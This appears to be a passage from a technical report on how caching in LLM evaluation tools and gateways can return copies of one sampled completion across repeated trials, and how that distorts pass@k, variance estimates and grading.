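The shared-plan pass@5 is the average of 1 − 0.2⁵, which is nearly 1, and 1 − 0.9⁵, which is 0.41. In any one evaluation, the agent will look either almost certain to succeed within five attempts or more likely than not to fail all five.

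Running more trials of one shared plan hardly helps, because the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ as n grows. Here, a thousand such trials are equivalent to about two independent ones. Drawing a second plan helps more. If the cache entry expires halfway through ten trials, so that each of two separately drawn plans is used for five, the effective sample size rises from 1.8 to 3.4. The loss also depends on how much the plans' success rates differ. If the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, ρ is only 0.01, and ten trials of one shared plan are equivalent to 9.2 independent ones.

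### Evidence that early steps matter

Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated runs of coding agents token by token. For one model at temperature 1, the median pair of runs first differed at the fifth token after the shared instructions. At temperature 0, the median pair first differed at the 56th. In both cases the split came within about the first 1% of the run, so reusing only a cached first action would have removed the point where most runs diverge.

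In one of their examples, two runs attempted a task from Django, a web framework, at temperature zero. The runs matched for 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check," and their first commands differed. The first run searched a single file, inserted its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded. A response cache would have given both runs the same first command. But two runs can't show that the first command decided the outcome. Estimating ρ would take several different first commands and several continuations from each.

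Their figures do limit how large the error could be. In one configuration, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for such tasks, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the trials of each task had shared a cached beginning, the expected pass@5 would have been between 34.4% and 52.9%, and the expected pass^5 between 15.5% and 34.4%, depending on how much the first steps matter.

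*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the most variation between runs on complex tasks that involve several applications, and attributes this to the larger number of decision points at which runs can diverge. It also interprets one model's score of 0.10 in all three runs of a task as a consistent failure rather than chance. That interpretation is reasonable for fresh runs, but if the runs shared a cached beginning, one bad first step could have caused all three low scores.

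Some products cache this step. Redis' *Semantic caching* describes a setting that stores only the first message of a session, because later messages depend on the conversation. The same cache never stores replies that call a tool. Repeated trials would therefore reuse an agent's first reply if it was a written plan, but not if it was a tool call.

### Retry and repair loops

Many agents and harnesses retry when a reply is unusable. Suppose a harness allows three attempts at an answer in a fixed format, and the model gets the format wrong 10% of the time. With fresh samples, all three attempts fail in 0.1% of cases. If the harness resends the same request and the cache returns the first reply each time, all three fail in 10% of cases. If the model is right 70% of the time when its format is correct, caching lowers its average accuracy from 69.9% to 63%.

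Copying outputs between retries within a trial lowers average accuracy, unlike copying whole trials, which leaves it unbiased. The retries are part of the system under test, so its score on a single trial depends on the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, and copying reduces that chance.

A loop can avoid the fault by accident. If it adds the error message to the conversation before asking again, the history changes and the next request misses the cache. A loop that discards the failed attempt and starts again from the same text repeats the same request, so it can get the cached completion back. SpecFix, the repair tool in the case study by Dai and colleagues, works this way.

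Search methods repeat requests even more often. *Cache Saver* (Potamitis, Klein et al., 2025) examined five methods that solve problems through many model calls and found that about 50% to 65% of the prompts were duplicates. Some of these methods build a tree of partial solutions and send the same "next step" prompt repeatedly to get different branches. A cache that stores one reply per prompt would return the same branch every time, leaving the search no alternatives to choose from.

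DSPy caches model calls by default, so a simple loop around one of its modules can receive the same reply on every pass. According to DSPy's *Output Refinement*, the built-in retry modules avoid this by giving each attempt a different "rollout ID," a label that gets the request past the cache. DSPy's guidance for getting a new output is to combine a new ID with a temperature above zero.

If an evaluator repeats trials that each allow several attempts, the cache key needs both a trial number and an attempt number. If every trial labels its attempts 1, 2 and 3 and the key omits the trial number, the retries within a trial are fresh, but the second trial is a copy of the first. Inspect's cache key includes the epoch (trial) number but no attempt number, so an identical retry within one epoch would return the stored reply. Users can prevent this by adding their own attempt label to the key.

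### Cached graders

Apart from occasional unreliable tests, unit tests give the same program the same result, but a model grader's verdict on whether a completion is correct can vary between calls. Anthropic lists this variation among the drawbacks of model graders. If the grader's calls go through a cache, every later copy of a completion gets the same grade as the first.

The effect depends on how often completions match. Short answers often match, but long essays almost never do, so nearly every essay trial still gets a fresh grade. Suppose the model gives the same correct answer in all ten trials and the grader wrongly rejects it 10% of the time. With fresh grading, the question scores about 0.9. With caching, all ten trials share one grade, so the question scores 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. The average over many questions is the same in both cases.

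Grading each copy of a repeated answer afresh can inflate pass@k. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and the grader accepts it 5% of the time. The probability that at least one of ten fresh grades is an acceptance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, so expected pass@10 is 0.40 on a question the model never solves. Grading the answer once and reusing that grade gives an expected pass@10 of 0.05.

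A fixed grade per text is therefore reasonable when the evaluator wants to know how the model's answers vary, since the correctness of an answer doesn't change between trials. If two models share the cache, they also get the same grade for the same answer to a question. But a grade that is wrong by chance then applies wherever the text appears. Taking the majority of five fresh grades before storing the result would cut a random error rate of 10% to about 0.9%, but it would not correct mistakes the grader makes every time.

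Caching grades makes no sense when the grader's consistency is what the evaluator wants to measure, as in Ayyagari's re-runs.

Developers can also reuse cached completions while they revise a scorer, as Inspect's documentation suggests. If the scorer is a model, changing its instructions changes its cache key, so it grades the old completions again. Because the completions are the same, any change in the score comes from the grading.

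### Cached simulated users

Tests of customer-service agents often use a second model to play the customer, as τ-bench does. The first request to that model contains only its instructions and perhaps a fixed greeting from the agent, so it may be the same in every trial. A cache would then return the same opening message each time, even if the agent's own calls were not cached.

Suppose the simulated customer mentions the order number immediately in half of its openings, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time with the number and 60% without it. The average success rate is 0.75, and ρ = 0.15² / (0.75 × 0.25) = 0.12. Even with a correlation this small, ten trials that share an opening provide only as much information as 4.8 independent trials. Sharing the opening also raises the expected pass^8 from 0.10 to 0.22, which makes the agent look more than twice as reliable as it is.

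A benchmark can legitimately fix the opening message by writing it into the task, and the score then describes performance with that opening. A cache instead fixes one randomly sampled opening, and the evaluator reports the result as if it covered every opening the model might produce.

### Semantic caches

The caches described so far need an exact match, at least once the request has been tidied up. A semantic cache also returns a stored answer when a new prompt is similar to an old one. It converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the closest stored embedding. If the two are close enough, it returns the old answer without calling the model. *MemBoost* (2026) distinguishes false hits, which return the answer to a different question, from false misses, which only lose a possible saving.

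A threshold determines how similar two prompts must be for the cache to reuse an answer. In Redis, a distance threshold of 0 allows only exact matches, and 0.1 allows small changes of phrasing. Higher values risk returning wrong answers. No single threshold separates correct matches from incorrect ones, because a small change in wording can completely change the answer. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) gives the example of prompts that differ only in a constraint or an instruction. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) reports that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily.

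*Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested GPTCache on prompts that resembled one another but never repeated. An exact-match cache had no hits, and every GPTCache hit was wrong. Benchmarks often contain questions like these, written from one template with different names or numbers. On real user conversations in English, *InstCache* (2024) measured GPTCache hit rates of 22.0% at a similarity threshold of 0.9 and 17.7% at 0.95, and concluded that the matched prompts did not reliably mean the same thing.

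Stricter designs reduce the errors but reuse few answers. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) tested vCache, which learns a separate threshold for each stored answer to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. The error rate stayed far below the limit, but the hit rate was a few percent at most. An entry can't serve a request until it has been the closest match for at least four earlier requests, all of which go to the model.

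Even a semantic cache that never returned an unsuitable answer would be a problem for repeated trials, because a suitable answer can still be a copy. The error rates in these studies measure only whether the stored answer fits the new prompt. Adding "attempt 3" to a prompt forces a miss in an exact-match cache but may not in a semantic cache, because the two prompts remain very similar.

Semantic caches are especially unreliable for agent runs, and LiteLLM warns that they go "badly wrong on agentic traffic." A likely reason is that consecutive requests in a run share most of their text, so the cache may return the previous action when the agent needs the next one.

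Semantic caches also create dependence between questions. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions in 20 groups of five similar ones, and each group receives a single stored completion that fits all five questions and is right with probability 0.5. The benchmark then contains 20 independent results, and the true standard error is √(0.25/20), or 0.112. Clustering standard errors by question gives 0.05 because it treats the 100 questions as independent. Clustering by stored completion would correct the error bar, but the evaluator would need a log showing which completion answered each request. If some of the answers don't fit their questions, the score is also biased, and clustering can't correct that.

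Reuse does the most damage in tests that reword a question to see whether the answer changes. Bjarnason and colleagues cite studies in which spacing, punctuation or the order of examples substantially altered performance. *SemanticALLI* (2026) describes reusing answers across paraphrases as the purpose of semantic caching, which is useful in a product but defeats this test. If a model succeeds 90% of the time with one wording and 30% with another, a cache that treats them as equivalent gives both the same result, so the model appears unaffected by wording. The expected score for both is 90% if the first wording arrives first and 30% if the second does.

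### Caches that store only some replies

A cache may also reject certain replies. promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing prompts, does not store errors or empty responses. lmms-eval's *Response Cache*, part of a harness for models that handle images as well as text, rejects replies that are empty or contain only spaces. NVIDIA's cache never stores failed replies. These rules keep a temporary fault from being reused in later runs, but they mean that a rerun repeats only some of the first run's results.

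Suppose 60% of a model's replies are correct, 20% are wrong and 20% are empty, and the harness counts empty replies as failures. The first run scores 60%. On a rerun, the harness reuses the cached correct and wrong replies but resamples the questions that got empty ones. If the chances are the same for every question, 60% of the new replies are correct, which adds 12 points. The score rises to 72% although the model hasn't changed. A third run gives 74.4%, and further reruns approach 75%, the share of non-empty replies that are correct.

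In general, if a fraction a of replies is correct and a fraction e goes unstored, the expected score after r reruns is

a · (1 − e^(r+1)) / (1 − e).

By the same formula, reruns can make a model look more dangerous than it is. If a model answers harmful requests with an empty reply 80% of the time and complies 20% of the time, the measured compliance rate rises from 20% to 36% on the first rerun and approaches 100% with enough reruns.

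Selective storage can bias even a first run if the evaluator repeats trials and the cache key contains only the request. In the 60/20/20 example, an empty reply isn't stored, so the next trial samples again. The first non-empty reply is stored and reused for all the remaining trials. With five trials per question, the expected average accuracy is about 71% instead of 60%. Reusing replies leaves the average unbiased only if the choice of which to reuse doesn't depend on the result.

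The size of the bias depends on why the reply was empty and whether a rerun would change it. lmms-eval caches only requests without random sampling, so a model that returned an empty reply once will usually do so again. If the network failed before the model answered, the request should be rerun. If the model used up its token limit or declined to answer, the empty reply is part of its behavior and should count.

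Mustahsan and colleagues recorded timeouts and unrecoverable errors as incorrect answers because users would experience them as failures. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* calculated its measure of run-to-run variation both for all runs and for only those in which the agent made a genuine attempt, and warned that choosing runs by their outcome can bias the estimate. A cache that discards empty replies also selects runs by their outcome, but the selection goes unreported.

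## How evaluation tools treat repeated requests

When a request is repeated, some evaluation tools return the stored completion, some never reuse sampled completions, and some keep a separate completion for each repeat. Some caches return copies by design, so that developers can rescore old results. Repeating trials through such a cache and counting the copies as new draws can make pass@k and repeated-trial estimates unreliable.

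### Keys without a repeat index

NeMo Evaluator, NVIDIA's software for running benchmarks against a model's API, can place a cache between the benchmark code and the API. The cache key is a SHA-256 hash of the whole request with its fields sorted. It includes the temperature but no repeat number, and the documented procedure makes no exception for sampled requests. If a user turns on `reuse_cached_responses` and a benchmark sends the same question ten times at temperature 1, one request at a time, the benchmark receives one fresh completion and nine copies of it. A benchmark that puts a different seed in each request would avoid this, because the hash includes the seed.

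Those details come from version 0.1.0 of the documentation. NVIDIA has since released version 0.2.5, so the current cache may differ. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Configuration Parameters* recommends temperature 0 for reproducible results, and reusing completions changes the results least at that setting.

The LangChain framework uses a similar key, which LangChain's *Caches* describes as the prompt and a string of model settings, such as the model's name, temperature and length limit. LangChain doesn't cache unless a developer turns caching on, but according to LangChain's *cache*, a model with no cache setting of its own uses the program's global cache if there is one. Someone who evaluates a finished application may therefore get copies of earlier completions from a cache that its developers added to save money in production. Setting `cache` to false on the model prevents this.

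LangSmith, LangChain's evaluation service, offers both repetitions and a cache. LangChain recommends repetitions because model outputs vary, and each repetition reruns the application and all its evaluators. A separate setting saves API results to disk so that later experiments can reuse them for identical calls. LangChain doesn't explain how the two features interact. If an experiment with five repetitions is run again, the second run can reuse stored results from the first, but it isn't clear whether it would get five different results or the same result five times.

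The older of two caches in lmms-eval, which users turn on with an environment variable, stores each answer under the task name and question ID. In the documented example, the model code checks every request against the stored answers before it sends any, so repeats that arrive together on a first run all go to the model. On the next run, the repeats all match the same ID, so they all get the same stored answer.

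This key also leaves out the temperature. If an evaluator runs a benchmark at temperature zero and then runs five repeats at temperature 1, the repeats can all return the answers from temperature zero. Copies normally leave average accuracy unbiased, but these would estimate accuracy at temperature zero instead of temperature 1. Song and colleagues found that the difference in accuracy between the two settings can be large.

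Lighteval, Hugging Face's evaluation tool, automatically caches predictions for all its built-in model types. *Caching System* describes one file of predictions per task, in a folder whose name includes a hash of the model's configuration, so changing the temperature starts a new cache. Hugging Face recommends the cache for running the same evaluation several times and doesn't discuss repeated sampling. If someone runs a benchmark five times to measure how much the score varies, the last four runs may reload the first run's predictions and give a standard deviation of zero. Deleting the folder between runs avoids this.

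Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, stores the complete result of an agent's run under the name of the test case. The reuse is intentional, since it lets developers run an expensive agent once and then revise the evaluators that score it. The software checks before it starts that every case has a unique name, so a developer who wants five separate runs of one case has to list it under five names. But running the experiment again with the same storage folder returns the old results. Because the case name doesn't identify the agent, a developer who switches to a new model and keeps the folder will score the old model again.

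At least one tool deliberately reuses a stored agent run across repeats. Version 0.9.0 of swink-agent-eval, a small Rust library, includes a test named `cached_invocation_serves_all_num_runs_iterations`. These repeats can show how much a model grader's scores vary, but not how much the agent's outputs vary.

### Refusing to reuse sampled completions

The cache in lm-evaluation-harness is off unless the user gives it a file path. When it is on, the harness checks `do_sample`, the setting that turns on token sampling. If `do_sample` is true, the harness logs a warning and calls the model for every request. It still writes the sampled completions to the cache but never reads them back.

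If a request sets a temperature but not `do_sample`, the cache handles it as if its answer were fixed, because the code treats a missing `do_sample` as false and doesn't check the temperature. An example in LM Evaluation Harness' *CLI Reference*, the guide to the tool's commands, sets the temperature to 0.8 and the nucleus threshold to 0.95 without mentioning `do_sample`. The source code in LM Evaluation Harness' *Entry Points* merges such settings into the task's own without adding `do_sample`, so the request lacks it unless the task already sets it. The same code does print a reminder that sampling needs `do_sample=True`.

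Whether the model then samples depends on the software that runs it. Most hosted services have no `do_sample` setting and sample whenever the temperature is above zero, so the harness can cache a sampled completion from them. The harness looks up the whole list of requests before calling the model, so the fault would appear only on a rerun, when every repeat of a question would return the last completion stored. For a question with p = 0.4, the expected pass@5 would fall from 0.92 to 0.40 between two runs of the same command.

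The key also omits the model's name, which affects fixed answers too. It is a hash of the request's type and arguments, so the user's file path is all that separates one model's answers from another's. If two models share a path, the second gets the first one's stored answers and, on a fully cached benchmark, the same score.

Even with the cache off, a second run may add no new trials. The harness sets its random seeds at the start of every run, by default to 0 for Python and 1234 for PyTorch, the library that usually does the sampling for a local model. Two runs of the same command therefore start from the same random state and can produce the same completions, apart from rounding differences. Changing the `--seed` option produces new completions.

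The newer cache in lmms-eval uses a broader test, treating a request as random if the temperature is above zero, if `do_sample` is true, or if the request asks for more than one output. These requests always go to the model, and the cache never stores their completions for reuse. The developers say they want repeats above temperature zero to give distinct results, and their test suite covers this case.

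This fixes the problem for requests that set only a temperature, but not for requests that set none. Many hosted services sample at temperature 1 when a request doesn't specify a temperature. Under lmms-eval's documented rules, such a request counts as deterministic unless the tool fills in a temperature first. A separate log records every response and whether the tool classed its request as deterministic, so users can check.

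### A repeat index in the key

Inspect's cache is off by default, and its entries last a week. The cache key includes the epoch number, so five epochs give five fresh draws. If the evaluator later runs ten epochs with the same settings, the first five come from the cache and the model produces five more.

Within one epoch, an identical call returns the stored completion once the first call has finished, as with the retries discussed earlier. The default cache key contains only the epoch, the model's name and address, the message history, the generation settings and the available tools.

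If a system under test asks the model for five answers and returns the most common one, caching makes all five copies of the same answer, so voting gains nothing. The epochs are still independent, so the error bars are correct, but they describe the system's performance without the benefit of voting. The cache key also omits the question's ID, so two benchmark questions with identical text share a completion in each epoch.

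Developers can use Inspect's `scopes` option to add an attempt number to the cache key. Setting `per_epoch=False` removes the epoch from the key, so every epoch gets the same completion. This would defeat the purpose of repeated trials for the model under test, but it can suit a grader.

Inspect also warns that a model name may be an alias for a version that the provider later replaces. If that happens between the run with five epochs and the run with ten, the first five completions for each question come from the old version and the last five from the new one. Using the full version name avoids mixing them.

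HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford University, relies on the caller to distinguish repeated requests. According to HELM's *Model request API*, identical requests should get different responses if their `random` fields have different values. The field is empty by default, so a program that repeats a request through a persistent cache has to set a different value each time to get new completions. The program can also ask for several completions in a single request, and the cached result then contains all of them.

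DSPy caches completions in memory and on disk by default, and its documentation advises users who need different responses to turn the cache off. In 2025, version 3.0.3 added another option, the `rollout_id` label, which DSPy's retry modules use. DSPy includes the label in the cache key but removes it before sending the request, so a repeated request with a new label goes to the model again and the new result can still be cached.

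A companion change, DSPy's *Raise temperature when doing multiple rollouts (and warn otherwise)*, made the built-in retry modules run at temperature 1.0. A developer who sets the model to 0.2 and wraps it in one of these modules is therefore evaluating it at 1.0. The change also added a warning when someone uses a rollout ID with a temperature of zero or none.

An evaluator who repeats whole trials with `BestOfN` can get copies instead of new samples. This module makes up to N attempts and keeps the best, numbering the attempts upward from the model's own rollout ID, or from 0 if there is none. With N = 3 and no ID, every trial of a question uses IDs 0, 1 and 2, so later trials reuse the first trial's cached completions.

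If five trials of three attempts each have starting IDs 1 to 5, their attempts overlap. The first trial uses IDs 1, 2 and 3, the second uses 2, 3 and 4, and so on, so the trials cover only seven IDs instead of 15. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, the results of neighboring trials have a correlation of 0.59. Spacing the starting IDs at least three apart makes the trials independent.

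### How promptfoo changed its policy

promptfoo caches by default and keeps entries for 14 days. Until April 2026 it avoided copied repeats in the simplest way, by turning off the cache for any run with more than one repeat. Rerunning such an evaluation meant paying for every call again, and an issue on the project's GitHub page asked for caching to work with repeats.

mldangelo-oai (2026), in *fix(cache): cache repeated evals by repeat index*, gave each repeat its own namespace, a label that the software adds to the front of every cache key. In a test with two repeats on OpenAI's service, the first run produced two different completions, and the rerun returned the same two from the cache. promptfoo also lets identical requests that are in progress at the same time share one response, so the change had to separate those by repeat as well. Otherwise, repeats sent together could have received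 copies even from an empty cache.

The first repeat has no label, which keeps it compatible with older cache entries. If a user runs an evaluation once and then again with three repeats, the first of the three is a copy of the earlier run, so the four results come from only three draws.

During the review, OpenAI's automated code reviewer, Codex, warned that the namespace didn't cover `afterEach` hooks, which are the user's own code that runs after each test. If such a hook reads from the cache, all repeats share its entries, so a hook that sends a model the same request after every test would get one reply and reuse it for every repeat. In their final review, the maintainer reported no bugs and didn't mention the hooks, and the change went into the main version on April 10.

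The update also changed what an existing command does. If a script runs five repeats every day for five days and pools the results, the pool now holds five draws per question, each recorded five times, instead of the 25 fresh draws it held under the old policy. promptfoo now tells users to add `--no-cache` if they want new completions on every run.

### A pool of limited size

Helicone, a service that sits between an application and its model providers, can store several responses to one request. Helicone's *LLM Caching* calls this store a bucket. Users have to turn caching on, and by default the bucket holds one response, so every repeat gets the same one. Ordinary plans allow up to 20 responses per bucket. Helicone sends requests to the model until the bucket is full, then answers later ones with a stored response chosen at random.

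With a bucket of 20, the first 20 repeats are fresh and the rest are copies. If an evaluator sends 100 repeats one after another, the average score is about as precise as one from 17 independent trials. For a question with p = 0.05, the expected pass@100 estimate is 0.64, while the true value is 0.994. An evaluation with 20 repeats or fewer avoids this problem on its first run. If the evaluator runs it again before the entries expire, after seven days by default, the bucket keeps filling from where the first run stopped. Two runs of 10 repeats are therefore both fresh, but if each run has 20 repeats, the second consists entirely of copies.

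Helicone also has a setting called a cache seed, a label that creates a separate cache and doesn't affect sampling. Giving each repeat its own label has the same effect as a repeat index. Another setting makes the cache ignore chosen fields of the request, such as a request ID. If only the ID distinguished the repeats, ignoring it makes the cache return copies of the same completion.

The table compares the tools as documented in December 2026, except where it gives another version.

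| Tool | What keeps repeats apart | Is the cache on by default? | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA NeMo Evaluator, 0.1.0 | Nothing, if the requests are identical | Reuse is a user setting | Copies of sampled completions |
| LangChain | Nothing | No, unless the program sets a global cache | An application's cache can affect its evaluation |
| lmms-eval, older cache | Nothing after the first run | No | Key also omits the temperature |
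| Hugging Face Lighteval | Not documented | Yes | A new run may reload the last one |
| Strands Agents | Unique case names | No | Key omits the agent |
| lm-evaluation-harness | No reuse if `do_sample` is true | No | Requests with only a temperature |
| lmms-eval, newer cache | No reuse if the settings imply sampling | No | Requests with no temperature |
| Inspect | Epoch number | No | Identical calls within an epoch |
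| HELM | `random` field | User chooses the type of store | Field is empty by default |
| DSPy, since 3.0.3 | `rollout_id` | Yes | Caller must supply and space the IDs |
| promptfoo, since April 2026 | Repeat index | Yes | `afterEach` hooks |
| Helicone | Up to 20 stored responses | No | Copies once the bucket is full |

### A second cache behind the harness

An evaluation harness can handle repeated requests correctly and still record copies of the same completion if its requests pass through another cache. Many organizations send all their model calls through a gateway such as LiteLLM. When its cache is on, LiteLLM returns the stored response to a repeated request.

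If Inspect runs five epochs through such a gateway, its five cache keys differ, so all five lookups miss and it sends five requests. The epoch number exists only in Inspect's key, so the requests are identical when they reach LiteLLM. The model generates a completion for the first, and LiteLLM returns copies of it for the other four. Inspect then stores the same completion under five different keys. Turning off the gateway's cache later doesn't repair these entries, and reruns will return the copies until the entries expire.

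Skipping the cache in an evaluation tool doesn't prevent a gateway from reusing sampled completions. For example, lm-evaluation-harness would skip its own cache and send five identical requests, but the gateway could answer them from its cache. The number of fresh draws can also depend on the gateway's configuration. LiteLLM's in-memory cache belongs to a single worker process, so a gateway with four workers might produce up to four draws of the same request.

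The evaluator can turn off caching at the gateway for the evaluation, or make each repeated request differ in a field that the gateway includes in its cache key. Using a different sampling seed for each repeat does this without changing the prompt, provided that the model service accepts seeds.

### Reported faults

Nobody appears to have shown that copied completions distorted a published score, either in a paper or on a leaderboard. The public record consists mostly of code changes and user reports. The comment in lm-evaluation-harness describes a precaution. The promptfoo issue about repeats concerned a missing feature, since the old policy of turning off the cache had already prevented copies.

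promptfoo did have a documented fault of a related kind. In *fix: include vars in python provider cache key*, typpo (2024), one of its developers, changed the key for models that users call through their own Python scripts. The old key left out a test's variables, the values that differ from one test to the next. Two tests with the same prompt text but different variables could therefore share an answer. This would have affected single trials as well as repeats.

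A SambaNova user received the same poem on every request at temperature 1. This is the closest thing to a report of a cache returning copies of one completion for repeated requests, but the company never confirmed that a cache was responsible.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. In most set-ups, reused completions don't bias average accuracy, so an affected score can look normal. HELM and NeMo Evaluator mark responses that came from their caches, but published scores don't usually include those marks.

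### Bypassing the cache or indexing it

Bypassing the cache for sampled requests needs only one correct check in one place, but it costs more because every rerun repeats every model call. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 questions ten times each, then revises the scoring code five times, rerunning the evaluation each time. The six runs need 12,000 model calls with a bypass, compared with 2,000 if the cache key includes a repeat index.

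New completions also make revisions of the scoring code harder to compare. If every question has p = 0.5, the difference between two runs of 2,000 fresh trials has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point change caused by the scoring code would be hard to detect. With an indexed cache, both versions score the same completions, and any difference comes from the code. A tool that bypasses its cache allows the same comparison if it logs all completions and can rescore them. If a run stops after 1,900 of its 2,000 calls, an indexed cache also lets it resume with the last 100, while a run that bypasses the cache has to start again unless the harness has another way to resume.

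Indexing works only if every call carries the right repeat number. The main loop of a harness can easily supply this number, but a trial may also include retries, votes, graders, simulated users and hooks, each of which can repeat a request within the trial. The repeat number is missing or isn't enough for Inspect's calls within an epoch and for promptfoo's hooks. Two research systems, Cache Saver and Mnimi, handle some of this bookkeeping. With an index, running a command twice normally replays the cached outputs, so an evaluator who wants more data has to use new numbers or turn off the cache.

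Both policies are weakest when a request omits a setting. lm-evaluation-harness assumes that a request is deterministic if `do_sample` is absent, and HELM treats two otherwise identical requests as the same if neither sets `random`. Either omission can produce duplicate completions without an error. A safer rule would treat every request as sampled unless it sets the temperature to zero, and would reuse a sampled completion only for a call that includes an index. Forgetting a setting would then lead to an extra model call rather than a duplicate completion.

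## Caches that store independent draws, and when sharing draws is sound

A cache can reuse completions without giving repeated trials the same draw if it stores a list of draws for each prompt and tracks which ones an experiment has already used. Cache Saver and Mnimi, two research systems from 2025, both work this way but differ in how a programmer specifies which requests need new draws.

### What stored completions are good for

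Returning a stored completion takes almost no compute and gives a developer the same text every time. Suppose an agent crashes in one trial out of 200 because the model left a bracket open and the harness couldn't parse the reply. If the developer changes the parser and reruns the trial with fresh sampling, the crash probably won't recur, whether or not the change worked. If the developer reuses the stored completion, the new parser receives the same faulty text. Users of hosted models can't rely on temperature zero to reproduce that text. Thinking Machines Lab found that model services are not deterministic even at that setting.

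Researchers can also publish the stored completions behind a result. msv-lab's guide to its *Mnimi* code describes a way to copy only the completions that one experiment used into a separate, smaller cache. Another group could then run the published code without paying for the model, check that it gives the published numbers, and try a different scorer on the same completions.

### How Cache Saver hands out draws

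For each combination of prompt and sampling settings, Cache Saver keeps a list of completions in the order the model produced them. Each experiment has a label, called a namespace, and the cache counts how many completions from each list a namespace has received. If a namespace has already used u completions and asks for n more, it gets numbers u + 1 to u + n. When the list holds L completions, the cache has to request

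max(0, u + n − L)

new ones from the model.

Potamitis and colleagues illustrate this with three search programs that send the same prompt. The first asks for three completions, the second for two and the third for four. The first then asks for two more.

| Request | Already used by this namespace | Already stored | New draws | Completions returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Namespace 1 asks for 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | R1, R2, R3 |
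| Namespace 2 asks for 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | R1, R2 |
| Namespace 3 asks for 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | R1, R2, R3, R4 |
| Namespace 1 asks for 2 more | 3 | 4 | 1 | R4, R5 |

The model produces five completions, and the cache uses them to fill requests for eleven completions. No namespace receives the same draw twice, so each experiment is sound on its own. The third program's four completions are independent trials, so the usual estimators of pass@k and pass^k apply to them.

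Pooling the experiments would bring back the original problem. The first three requests return nine completions, but these come from only four draws. R1 and R2 each appear three times, R3 twice and R4 once.

The cache locks a prompt's list while it serves a request, so two simultaneous requests from one namespace can't take the same entry. It also sorts each batch of requests by a fixed identifier before sending it, because otherwise R1 and R2 might go to different parts of the program on a rerun. Potamitis and colleagues guarantee the same order only when all the waiting requests fit into one batch.

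A post by the developers, au-clan (2025), compares namespaces to random seeds. The comparison can mislead, because a new seed normally gives new draws, while a new namespace returns the same stored draws, starting again at R1.

In the package's documentation, Potamitis and colleagues show that asking the same question twice through one client, the object that sends requests to the model, gives two different draws, while repeating it through a new client returns the stored answer. A script that creates a new client for each of five trials would therefore record five copies of one completion. To get five separate draws, the script has to send all five trials through the same client and namespace. Potamitis and colleagues also show on the project's website that restarting the program under the same namespace replays the old results. To extend an experiment from five trials to ten, the program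 has to request all ten, and the cache will supply the first five.

### Duplicate prompts and savings

Potamitis and colleagues tested Cache Saver on the five problem-solving methods mentioned earlier. The five tasks were arithmetic puzzles, programming, science problems, questions that require several documents, and writing sonnets. The share of prompts that were duplicates varied widely between methods:

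| Method | How it works | Duplicate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| RAP | Plans with a tree search in which the model predicts the result of each action | 90.9% |
| Fleet of Agents | Runs several agents and resamples the promising ones | 75.4% |
| Tree of Thoughts | Searches a tree of partial solutions | 75.1% |
| ReST-MCTS* | Searches a tree with the help of a model that scores each step | 60.8% |
| ReAct | Alternates between reasoning and actions | 25.6% |

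ReAct had few duplicates because it made only two retries. Across tasks, the share ranged from 55% for sonnets to 75% for the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24.

The main comparison used ten runs of each experiment with and without Cache Saver. On average, the cache reduced the cost of running GPT-4.1-Nano, a small hosted model, by about 25%. It reduced estimated carbon emissions from Llama 4 Scout, which ran on the researchers' own machine, by about 35%.

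A single experiment that starts with an empty cache and uses one namespace can't reuse any completions. It can still save money because Cache Saver merges identical requests into one call for several completions, so the provider charges for the prompt only once.

Reuse between experiments saves more. Potamitis and colleagues ran Tree of Thoughts with 27 combinations of settings, and the cache made this six times cheaper. The cache also made it 2.5 times cheaper to test versions of Fleet of Agents with one component removed, and about two times cheaper to compare different methods. More similar experiments shared more prompts. These three results come from single runs, so they are less certain than the main comparison.

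On three of the tasks, providers' own optimizations, such as prompt caching, reduced costs by 0% to 6%, while Cache Saver reduced them by 30% to 48%. Using both saved slightly more than Cache Saver alone.

### Why similar averages do not establish independence

In the main comparison, answer quality with and without Cache Saver was statistically indistinguishable. Potamitis and colleagues take this as strong support for their claim that the cache preserves the model's statistical behavior. They then allowed reuse inside an experiment by dividing the benchmark's puzzles among several namespaces, up to one namespace per puzzle. Quality still didn't change detectably, and they suggest that users could choose this setting to save more money.

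When puzzles have separate namespaces, one can reuse another's draws. In the Game of 24, adding the twos in 2, 2, 6 and 8 leaves 4, 6 and 8, and so does multiplying the 1 and the 4 in 1, 4, 6 and 8. If the program asks the model for the next step from 4, 6 and 8, both puzzles can receive the same completion. When puzzles shared draws this way, about 50% of Tree of Thoughts' responses and 43% of Fleet of Agents' came from the cache.

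No puzzle received the same draw twice, so repeated requests for a next step still returned new suggestions, and there was no reason for the average score to fall. The experiment didn't test reuse within a puzzle, which can stop a search from finding alternatives and lower its score.

Sharing draws between puzzles changes the standard error but not the expected score. Suppose a model solves each of 100 puzzles with probability 0.4, and sharing gives both puzzles in each pair the same result. The expected score stays at 40%, but the true standard error rises from 4.9 to 6.9 percentage points. An evaluator can't detect this increase by comparing average scores, however many runs they make.

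A better test would compare how much the scores vary between runs, but ten runs are too few. With ten runs on each side, a standard test of two variances finds a significant difference only when one observed variance is at least about four times the other. In the example with paired puzzles, the variance only doubles, which the test would detect about one time in six. The case for Cache Saver's independence within a namespace therefore rests on its design, which never returns a draw twice, and not on the similar averages.

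### Mnimi's two kinds of model

Mnimi lets programmers mark each part of a program as needing repeated answers or new ones. Dai and colleagues treat a model as a source that returns an endless sequence of independent completions for any prompt. Mnimi's `Repeatable` wrapper starts every call at the beginning of the stored completions, while its `Independent` wrapper continues from where the last call stopped.

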